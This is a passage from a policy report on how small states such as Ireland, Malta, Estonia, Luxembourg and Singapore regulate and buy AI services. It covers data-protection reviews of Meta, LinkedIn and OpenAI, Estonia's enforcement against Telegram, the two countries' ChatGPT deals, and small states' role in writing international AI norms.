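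| Company | Plan | Changes after the DPC stepped in |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Train its language model on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts | Paused in June 2024. Later gave users more notice and an easier way to object, and improved its filters |
| LinkedIn | Train its own generative AI models on members' data | Used less data from a shorter period, improved protection for under-18s, and filtered out some sensitive content, such as trade union pages |
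| OpenAI | Launch ChatGPT Agent, which can shop or book a table for its user | Explained the risks better and told users to monitor the agent |
| Etsy | Launch a customer service chatbot | Linked to information about the chatbot and stated how long it would keep transcripts |

The Meta case is the most impressive. Meta paused its plans at the DPC's request and was still sending revised documents eight months later. LinkedIn's changes also affected what went into its models. OpenAI and Etsy mainly changed what they told users, which was useful but left their products mostly unchanged.

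The DPC stresses that it has not approved Meta's or LinkedIn's training as lawful. It required both companies to report on how well their safeguards work, and it can still open an inquiry. The threat of an inquiry is presumably a large part of why they cooperate. Singapore also prefers to talk to companies, and its Personal Data Protection Act could give it a similar threat in disputes over personal data.

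The talks with X produced less. In April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train its Grok models. After several rounds of questions, the DPC was still gathering information at the end of the year. By then xAI had released a new generation of the model, Grok 4.

None of these reviews tested whether a model could help with a cyber attack or escape its developer's control. The DPC did get OpenAI to demonstrate the inner workings of ChatGPT Agent and its safeguards before launch, so a small regulator can see more than the finished product. But the DPC reviewed them for data protection, and assessing the agent's capabilities would have required different tests and staff.

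### Was Ireland a bottleneck?

Critics say Ireland became a bottleneck. So many large companies are based there that a slow decision in Dublin delays enforcement for the whole EU. La Quadrature du Net criticised the Irish authority in the same statement that welcomed Luxembourg's fine, according to MLex's *Amazon’s massive GDPR fine is ‘historic,’ complainant says* (2021).

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) rejects what it calls an "unfair narrative" that it is soft on Big Tech. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025) reports that, while asking the government for more money, the DPC pointed to its €4 billion in fines and said it had to act as lead regulator for global companies on a tiny fraction of their budgets. The DPC had 280 staff and €29.4 million for all its work, while the European Commission had 270 staff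 and €55 million for the Digital Services Act alone. The DPC asked for about €10 million more for 2026 and got about €3 million. The government had also made it pause recruitment for several weeks in a year when it wanted to hire 78 people.

Both sides have a point. The DPC cannot control how long the courts take, and the Amazon case shows that another small regulator was not much faster. But funding does not explain why the DPC went to court to avoid a wider investigation of Meta. The nearly five years between the report and the draft in the Tullamore case are also hard to defend.

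The Irish government also has mixed incentives. It funds the regulator, but the companies the regulator supervises employ many people in Ireland and pay a lot of tax there. This may make the government slow to fund more investigators, though it doesn't prove that ministers protected anyone. People in the other 26 EU countries depend on those investigators too, but have no vote on the budget.

### Malta's crypto licence

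Under the EU's crypto rules, a firm licensed in one member state can serve customers in all of them. In July 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national financial regulators, published a review of how the Malta Financial Services Authority had licensed one unnamed crypto firm.

The review found that the Maltese regulator had adequate staff and good expertise. But its licensing process only partially met ESMA's expectations, because the regulator had approved the firm while some important issues were unresolved. This kind of failure is in some ways more worrying than a staff shortage, because extra money would not necessarily fix it. Malta had been trying to attract crypto firms since 2018, and a regulator in that position can feel pressure to approve applications quickly.

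One licence is not enough to judge a whole regulator, and the review also showed the system working, since somebody outside Malta checked. But in September 2025 the French, Italian and Austrian regulators called for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto firms directly. If larger states stop trusting a small state's decisions, they may try to move the power elsewhere. The same could happen to AI sandboxes if their exit reports are too generous.

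### Estonia and Telegram

Estonia's experience with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is closer to what most small states will face, because few large platforms have their European base in Estonia. The European Commission supervises the very largest platforms. For the others, the country where the company or its EU representative is based has the main responsibility. Estonia's coordinator is the TTJA (CPTRA in English), the consumer and technical regulator that will also lead on AI.

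In 2025 the TTJA passed five complaints to other countries, according to *Digiteenuste koordinaatori tegevusaruanne*, its annual report as Digital Services Coordinator. Three went to Ireland, about Facebook and TikTok, and two to the Netherlands, about the gaming companies Roblox and G2A. The TTJA did not hear what the other regulators did about the complaints and knew of no formal investigation that resulted.

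Estonia did better when it contacted platforms directly, as the law allows any national authority to do:

| Type of order in 2025 | Sent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove illegal content | 14 | Platforms removed it in 12 cases and ignored 2 orders |
| Provide information | 10 | Platforms supplied it in 7 cases, refused once, agreed once but never sent it, and ignored 1 order |

Success in 12 out of 14 cases is respectable for a country of 1.4 million people. But the requests were narrow, such as removing a misleading advertisement or a page selling illegal products, and a platform can comply with them in minutes without changing how it works.

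The messaging service Telegram caused the most trouble. It repeatedly missed deadlines, and once it confirmed receiving an order without saying what it had done in response. The TTJA also issued two orders to restrict a total of 55 Telegram channels that showed media content under EU sanctions. Telegram's EU representative is in Belgium, so the TTJA stayed in regular contact with the Belgian coordinator. When Commission officials visited in November 2025, the TTJA urged them to check whether Telegram had enough EU users to come under the Commission's direct supervision.

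The TTJA used its limited power sensibly. It could not compel Telegram to reform, so it collected evidence of missed deadlines and gave it to the authorities that could. But it listed its concerns about Telegram as unresolved and planned to continue working with Belgium in 2026.

The TTJA also opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act against three service providers that had not published required transparency reports. The providers published the reports soon after the TTJA contacted them. Another case began with a tip from Germany that an Estonian company had broken the Act's child protection rules. The TTJA closed that case after finding that the company was too small for the rules to apply, and opened one under Estonian law instead.

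### What made enforcement possible

Five conditions helped these regulators act. For frontier models, the EU as a whole meets most of them, but Malta, Luxembourg and Estonia do not meet them on their own.

| Condition | Evidence from earlier cases | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Local establishment | Gave Luxembourg and Ireland the lead over Amazon, Meta and TikTok | Developers have offices in only a few small states, and an office gives the host no power over the model under the AI Act |
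| Clear legal mandate | The GDPR let the CNPD and DPC order changes and impose fines | The Commission has one under the AI Act. Singapore has no law on frontier models as such |
| Power to demand documents | Let regulators investigate practices that users could not see | The Commission can require documents and access to the model. Malta has to ask the AI Office |
| Money for long litigation | Luxembourg defended one decision for over four years | The Commission can afford it. A small state could probably afford one case at a time |
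| Backing from other states | The Board could support a lead authority or make it go further | Member states can advise and alert the Commission, but cannot order it to act |

The Commission can act against a developer that has only a representative in the EU and no local establishment, but Telegram's case shows that a representative gives regulators little more than an address. Amazon has offices, staff and assets in Luxembourg, so it would find an order much harder to ignore. If a frontier developer has little in Europe, the Commission's strongest threat is to keep its model off the market.

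Data protection law is the main exception to the table. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) can still demand documents from a frontier developer based there, inspect its offices and order it to stop using personal data unlawfully. If Malta has a question about training data, the DPC may be more useful to it than the AI Office.

The power to demand documents also has limits. During the DPC's inquiry, TikTok maintained that it did not store European users' data in China. In April 2025 it told the DPC that some of the data had been on Chinese servers, which it had discovered in February. The DPC opened a second inquiry and inspected TikTok's offices that November. A company can also be wrong about what an unreleased model can do, so a regulator needs some way to check its answers, which for a frontier model means testing it.

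Slow enforcement is a further problem. The CNPD took three years to reach a decision on Amazon, but its order still mattered because Amazon had used much the same legal ground for its advertising throughout. A frontier model could be several generations out of date after that long. A fine could still punish the developer and deter others, but it would come too late to make that model safer.

For frontier models, Ireland's talks with companies before a launch are therefore a better example than its fines. The DPC got Meta to pause within weeks or months, while its largest fines may take years to collect. The AI Office already prefers to start with talks, and it has stronger powers to back them. A small state can contribute by sending the office evidence early, as Estonia did with Telegram, and by asking for specific changes before a model reaches its citizens.

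## What influence do small states have through contracts and international norms?

As a customer, a government can also ask a developer for changes. Malta and Estonia have made deals to give large numbers of people AI tools from American companies. A contract can entitle a small state to things its laws do not, such as notice before the developer updates a model, but it can also make the government reluctant to act against its supplier.

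Small states also have influence when they help write international guidelines and rules. This costs little, but it is hard to tell whether a country's participation changed the result.

### What Estonia and Malta bought

Estonia's AI Leap programme provides AI tools and training to schools. The state pays half the cost and private companies pay the rest, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. The programme's app runs on OpenAI's ChatGPT Edu and has reached nearly all the country's 154 upper secondary schools. The AI Leap foundation, which runs the programme, planned to start with 20,000 students and 4,700 teachers, then add 10,000 students in autumn 2026.

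The Innovator's *Estonia's AI Leap* reports that OpenAI and Google both had to sign agreements that bar them from training their models on student data and require them to keep it in agreed data centres. Estonia's education ministry also negotiated with the French developer Mistral but found that its product was not ready. Estonia then postponed the start for students by a few months because it had not finished its own rules on protecting minors' data, according to ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation*.

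The price Estonia pays for ChatGPT Edu is not public. *Estonia Expands AI in Schools With ChatGPT Edu Rollout* puts the budget for the whole programme at €3.2 million, rising to €6 million in 2026. If 30,000 students take part, the 2026 budget comes to about €200 per student, some of which presumably pays for teacher training.

Malta's programme is open to everyone aged 14 or over. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) worked with the University of Malta to develop a free online course that takes about two hours. People who finish it can choose a free year of ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal Copilot, according to the Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026). Business Now reported that 15,839 people finished the course in the first seven weeks. By November the total was about 32,000, nearly 6% of the population.

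The government will not publish its agreement with OpenAI. Darren Carabott, an opposition member of parliament, asked for it in October 2026. The economy minister, Silvio Schembri, replied that it contained commercially sensitive information and offered to show it to Carabott in confidence, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. His reply did not include the price or either side's obligations.

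The Next Web (2026) put the retail value at about $130 million if every resident enrolled. At that rate, 32,000 subscriptions would be worth a little over $7 million. Malta may have paid much less, and some people will have chosen Microsoft's product.

The United States has published more about its own deal. In September 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the federal government, agreed terms with OpenAI for federal, state, local and tribal governments. OpenAI waived its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month and halved its usage prices, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) lists several other terms, including "most-favored" pricing, which normally means that no comparable customer gets a better price.

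| Term | Estonia | Malta | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Not public | Not public | No licence fee, half-price usage |
| Data | No training on student data, storage in agreed data centres | Not public | GSA's own AI terms apply, and OpenAI must report usage and savings |
| Length | No public details | One year per user, length of the agreement not public | To the end of 2028, with a review after one year |
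| Audit rights, notice of incidents, exit | No public details | Not public | Not among the main published terms |

Singapore's June 2026 agreement with Microsoft covers research on how governments could get access to models and involves no purchase. No comparably detailed information is public about Luxembourg's deals with AI companies.

### Why the small print matters

The terms in the last row of the table are the most useful for supervision. With audit rights, a government could check a supplier's promises about student data. With notice of incidents, it would learn about a leak before the news reported it. Good exit terms would let it move to another supplier without losing teachers' materials and students' work.

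The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) held workshops and meetings with eleven countries and territories to find out how they govern AI in practice. The main finding of UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026) is that many of the most consequential decisions happen outside policy frameworks, when officials buy software, sign contracts, install updates, or use AI without clear guidance.

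The eleven took part in UNDP's own AI programme, so they may not be typical, and workshops cannot measure how often each kind of decision matters. But the finding is consistent with Estonia's experience. Estonia used contracts to settle what two American companies could do with students' data, before it had finished its own rules on the subject.

A contract could require a supplier to give notice before it updates its software. Estonia's app asks students questions instead of simply giving them answers. Suppose OpenAI replaces the app's underlying model during exam season, and the new one gives the answer when a student asks twice. With two weeks' notice, AI Leap could test the new model on a few hundred typical homework questions first. Without notice, it would probably learn of the problem from a teacher after the change.

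AI Leap has at least looked for problems like this. It commissioned the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics to assess the programme, and the centre finished its work in June 2026. The expert team included an official from the EU's AI Office. An overview that AI Leap published lists twelve risks, and a better contract could reduce several of them:

- a supplier raises its prices, and the state budget cannot easily bear the cost
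- a service fails and disrupts teaching
- outsiders get hold of students' or teachers' data
- schools have too little control over the app to meet their own legal duties
- the app promotes values that conflict with those of the Estonian state.

The team also warned that an app built in Estonia might be worse and less secure than one that runs on a foreign cloud service. If so, Estonia's threat to leave the foreign provider would not be very convincing, at least until another supplier has a product Estonia would accept.

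### Does a small buyer have leverage?

Mohamed Shareef, a former technology minister of the Maldives, writes in *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels* that small states have few suppliers to choose from and that their contracts are too small to matter to a global company. He wants suppliers to disclose in advance any model change that affects who qualifies for a public service, to list their data sources and subcontractors, and to leave a copy of the model with a third party, who would release it under agreed conditions. But he accepts that small states cannot win such terms alone, and recommends that they bargain together through regional organisations.

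Shareef is probably right about money, since Malta's subscriptions would be a tiny sale for OpenAI even at full retail price. But Malta and Estonia could also offer publicity. OpenAI (2026) called the Maltese deal a world's first, and George Osborne, who runs its programme for governments, said he hoped other countries would follow. Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* describes what OpenAI is selling as a template. The need for a successful first example gives OpenAI a reason to be generous to a country of half a million people.

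This kind of leverage is strongest before the announcement, when the company wants a launch date and the government can still say no. After that, ministers have also staked their reputations on the programme. Countries that sign later will also have less to offer the company.

A small buyer can keep some leverage by using more than one supplier, as both countries do, and by signing short contracts. The University of Tartu's separate agreement with OpenAI ran for one year from 5 December 2025, according to the university's *ChatGPT Education*. With one-year contracts, the university can regularly ask for better terms, but OpenAI can also raise the price.

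Publishing contract terms would also help. Estonia knows what discount OpenAI gave the American government, so it can ask for the same one, but it can't ask for Malta's terms without knowing them. If small states want to bargain together, as Shareef suggests, they will have to stop agreeing to keep their contracts secret from each other.

Even a good contract covers only the product that the government buys. An Estonian student can close the school's app and open the ordinary ChatGPT, where Estonia's terms do not apply. A teacher who oversees technology at a Tallinn high school told The Innovator that most students want to keep the programs they already use. None of the known terms addresses the dangers of frontier models, such as their ability to break into computer networks.

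### Can a government police its own supplier?

California offers some reassurance that a government can buy from an AI company while suing it, and still be offered a discount. On 1 December 2026, the state completed a deal that gives its agencies ChatGPT Enterprise with no monthly fee per user and half-price usage. *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the deal came weeks after a lawsuit, and *OpenAI Signs Statewide Deal to Bring ChatGPT Enterprise to California's Public Servants* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the state's attorney general was suing OpenAI at the time.

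But California has nearly 40 million people. Its voters also elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so the department that negotiated the deal does not decide whom the attorney general sues.

Malta's MDIA both distributes the OpenAI subscriptions and represents the country on the EU's AI Board. Maltese diplomats put OpenAI in touch with the authority. If the Commission opens its expected investigation of OpenAI and consults the Board about testing a model, the official who speaks for Malta may come from the same authority that distributes OpenAI's product.

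Microsoft's Copilot could be a more direct problem for the MDIA. The AI Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the model and the product. But national authorities may be responsible for Copilot where it runs on models that Microsoft licenses from other companies. The MDIA could then have to investigate a product that it has given to thousands of people.

There is no evidence that the MDIA has treated either company leniently, but it has had few chances to because most of its enforcement powers have not taken effect yet. Malta could still easily remove the conflict of interest by asking the University of Malta or a ministry to distribute the subscriptions, since that work doesn't require AI expertise.

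Estonia has less of a conflict, because the education ministry and a foundation run AI Leap, while other bodies enforce data protection and product rules. The delay over minors' data also suggests that the government was willing to accept some embarrassment to follow the law, but its willingness to embarrass OpenAI has not yet been tested.

### Who writes the norms?

Small states have helped to write at least five international texts on AI. Only the EU's sandbox rules are binding.

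| Text | Who wrote it | What it asks for | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Playbook for Small States (2024) | Singapore and Rwanda, with contributions from 24 other countries | Training, access to data and computing, testing tools, use of existing laws | No |
| Singapore Consensus (2025, new edition in 2026) | Researchers from several countries, after a conference in Singapore | Research on assessing, building and controlling AI safely | No |
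| ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (2024) | Southeast Asian governments | Risk assessment and human oversight by companies | No |
| EU rules on AI sandboxes (2026) | The European Commission, with help from an AI Board subgroup that included Malta | Common procedures for applications, testing and exit reports | Yes, on member states |
| HUDERIA | A Council of Europe committee, with Malta taking part | Assessment of an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | No, but it supports a binding treaty |

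IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024) came out of the Forum of Small States, an informal group of 108 countries that Singapore helped set up in 1992. Members had told Singapore that they lacked money, data, AI experts and a significant voice in international discussions. The Playbook collects examples from countries that have dealt with some of these problems. Denmark, for instance, gathers Danish-language data and makes it freely available, and Switzerland helped found a network that shares supercomputers.

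The Playbook reflects Singapore's own views. One chapter suggests starting with existing laws and adding guidelines, which is how Singapore supervises AI at home. It also recommends open-source testing tools, with Singapore's AI Verify and Project Moonshot as the examples. Choosing the examples gives the compiler a mild and legitimate kind of influence. But the Playbook has little on how to negotiate with an AI developer, which might have helped Malta more than additional material on digital literacy.

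The Singapore Consensus is written more for researchers than for governments. Over 100 people from eleven countries, including the United States and China, contributed to the first edition. Few places could have comfortably hosted both American and Chinese contributors in 2025. The text does not require anyone to do the research, developers to share anything, or governments to fund anything, but getting the contributors to agree on what to study is still useful.

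The ASEAN guide is the clearest evidence that other countries used Singapore's work. Ministers from ASEAN's then ten members endorsed it in Singapore in February 2024. Its main recommendations have the same four parts as Singapore's earlier framework for companies, from internal governance to communication with customers. Singapore had a detailed text ready when its neighbours wanted one, which is often how a small country gets its wording adopted. But the guide is voluntary, so companies in all ten countries can ignore it.

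HUDERIA is a method for working out whom an AI system might harm, how badly, and what to do about it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, developed it to accompany its treaty on AI. Countries that join the treaty have to assess risks but can use a different method. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority took part in the drafting and helped the foreign ministry with AI events during Malta's presidency of the Council of Europe in 2025.

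Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD) works more through international networks than through written texts. It co-chairs UNESCO's network of AI supervisors, which cannot give orders to its members or to companies. Its peers elected it to the executive committee of the Global Privacy Assembly for 2026 to 2028, which the CNPD says is a first for Luxembourg. It has also studied the value of data protection in finance with its French and British counterparts. With only 79 staff, it probably benefits most from being able to get answers from larger authorities.

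### Influence or attendance?

By a strict test, a small state has influence when another government adopts its text or a developer changes its behaviour, and would not have done so anyway. Governments tend to use the word more loosely, to describe all of these activities. Estonia's school programme and Malta's work on the EU sandbox rules have the best records for applying the test.

OpenAI developed an app for Estonia that asks questions where ordinary ChatGPT would give an answer. Riin Saadjärv, who heads education technology at the Estonian ministry, told The Innovator that Estonian scientists helped to develop it and contributed their knowledge of how people learn. Students disliked the app at first, which suggests that it was different from what they were used to.

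Whether Estonia caused the change is less clear. In July 2025, OpenAI released a "study mode" for ordinary ChatGPT users that guides students in much the same way, so the company was already moving in this direction. The ban on training on student data may also have been easy to obtain, because universities in several countries had already bought ChatGPT Edu, which had stronger privacy protection than the consumer version. Estonia most plausibly influenced how the app was adapted to its own schools, but there is no sign that OpenAI changed the underlying model for Estonia.

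Malta's case is almost the reverse, with a very strong result but weak evidence that Malta caused it. The sandbox rules bind all 27 EU member states, so other governments certainly adopted the text. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) presented its own sandbox to the AI Board and helped with the draft. But the AI Act required the Commission to write these rules whether or not Malta took part, and other countries, including Spain, also had experience to offer.

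The AI Act already defined a sandbox plan in 2024, a year before the MDIA reported its work on the detailed rules, so the similarity between the EU's sandbox plan and Malta's "residency plan" does not show that Malta influenced the rules. Evidence of influence would be a clause that appeared after Malta proposed it and that no other member had suggested. Malta could settle much of the question with little effort by publishing its written comments on the draft.

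Estonia slightly changed what one company sells, and Malta may have slightly changed the obligations of 27 governments. Singapore's Consensus does worse on the part of the test about developers. A year after the first conference, Singapore still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Influence on research might take longer to appear and would be very hard to trace.

### Conveners and enforcers

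Supporters of this work argue that other countries trust small states to host talks because small states threaten nobody. A meeting on AI safety in Singapore does not look like an attempt to gain an advantage over rivals, as one in Washington or Beijing would. Small states also gain more than large ones from common rules, because their companies have tiny home markets and have to sell abroad.

Slovakia, with about 5.4 million people, is the best example. It presided over the Council of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, when the Council adopted its AI principles in 2019, and it chaired the working group that updated them in 2024. According to IMDA, the updated principles and definitions informed both the Council of Europe's treaty and the EU's AI Act. If so, voluntary wording that a small state helped negotiate ended up in a law with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. This account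 comes from a book that celebrates small states, and a different chair might have reached the same agreement, but the example does show that voluntary texts can become binding.

Critics reply that hosting conferences can replace enforcement. A government that hosts one can tell voters that it is leading on AI without antagonizing any company. Developers have good reason to attend, because a voluntary text imposes no obligations on them and may delay a compulsory one. The host wants a document that everyone will sign, so it has an incentive to leave out whatever the developers or the great powers would refuse. The officials who travel to these meetings are also often the only ones who could investigate a case at home.

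The critics' argument applies more to Malta and Luxembourg than to Singapore. Singapore has no law on frontier models to enforce, so its conferences do not take investigators away from cases against developers. But if a specialist at Malta's MDIA spends a month on an international draft in 2028, a complaint may have to wait. Small states may also have few other ways to influence frontier models. Malta could not order OpenAI to change one even if its officials did no international work.

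A small state could give its norms more influence by writing them into its contracts. Malta helped draft HUDERIA, and the country's first free subscriptions run out in May 2027. Before any renewal of the programme, it could ask OpenAI and Microsoft to complete a HUDERIA assessment of the products and let the MDIA publish a summary. Either company could refuse, but it would have to justify the refusal to a customer it had called a world leader.
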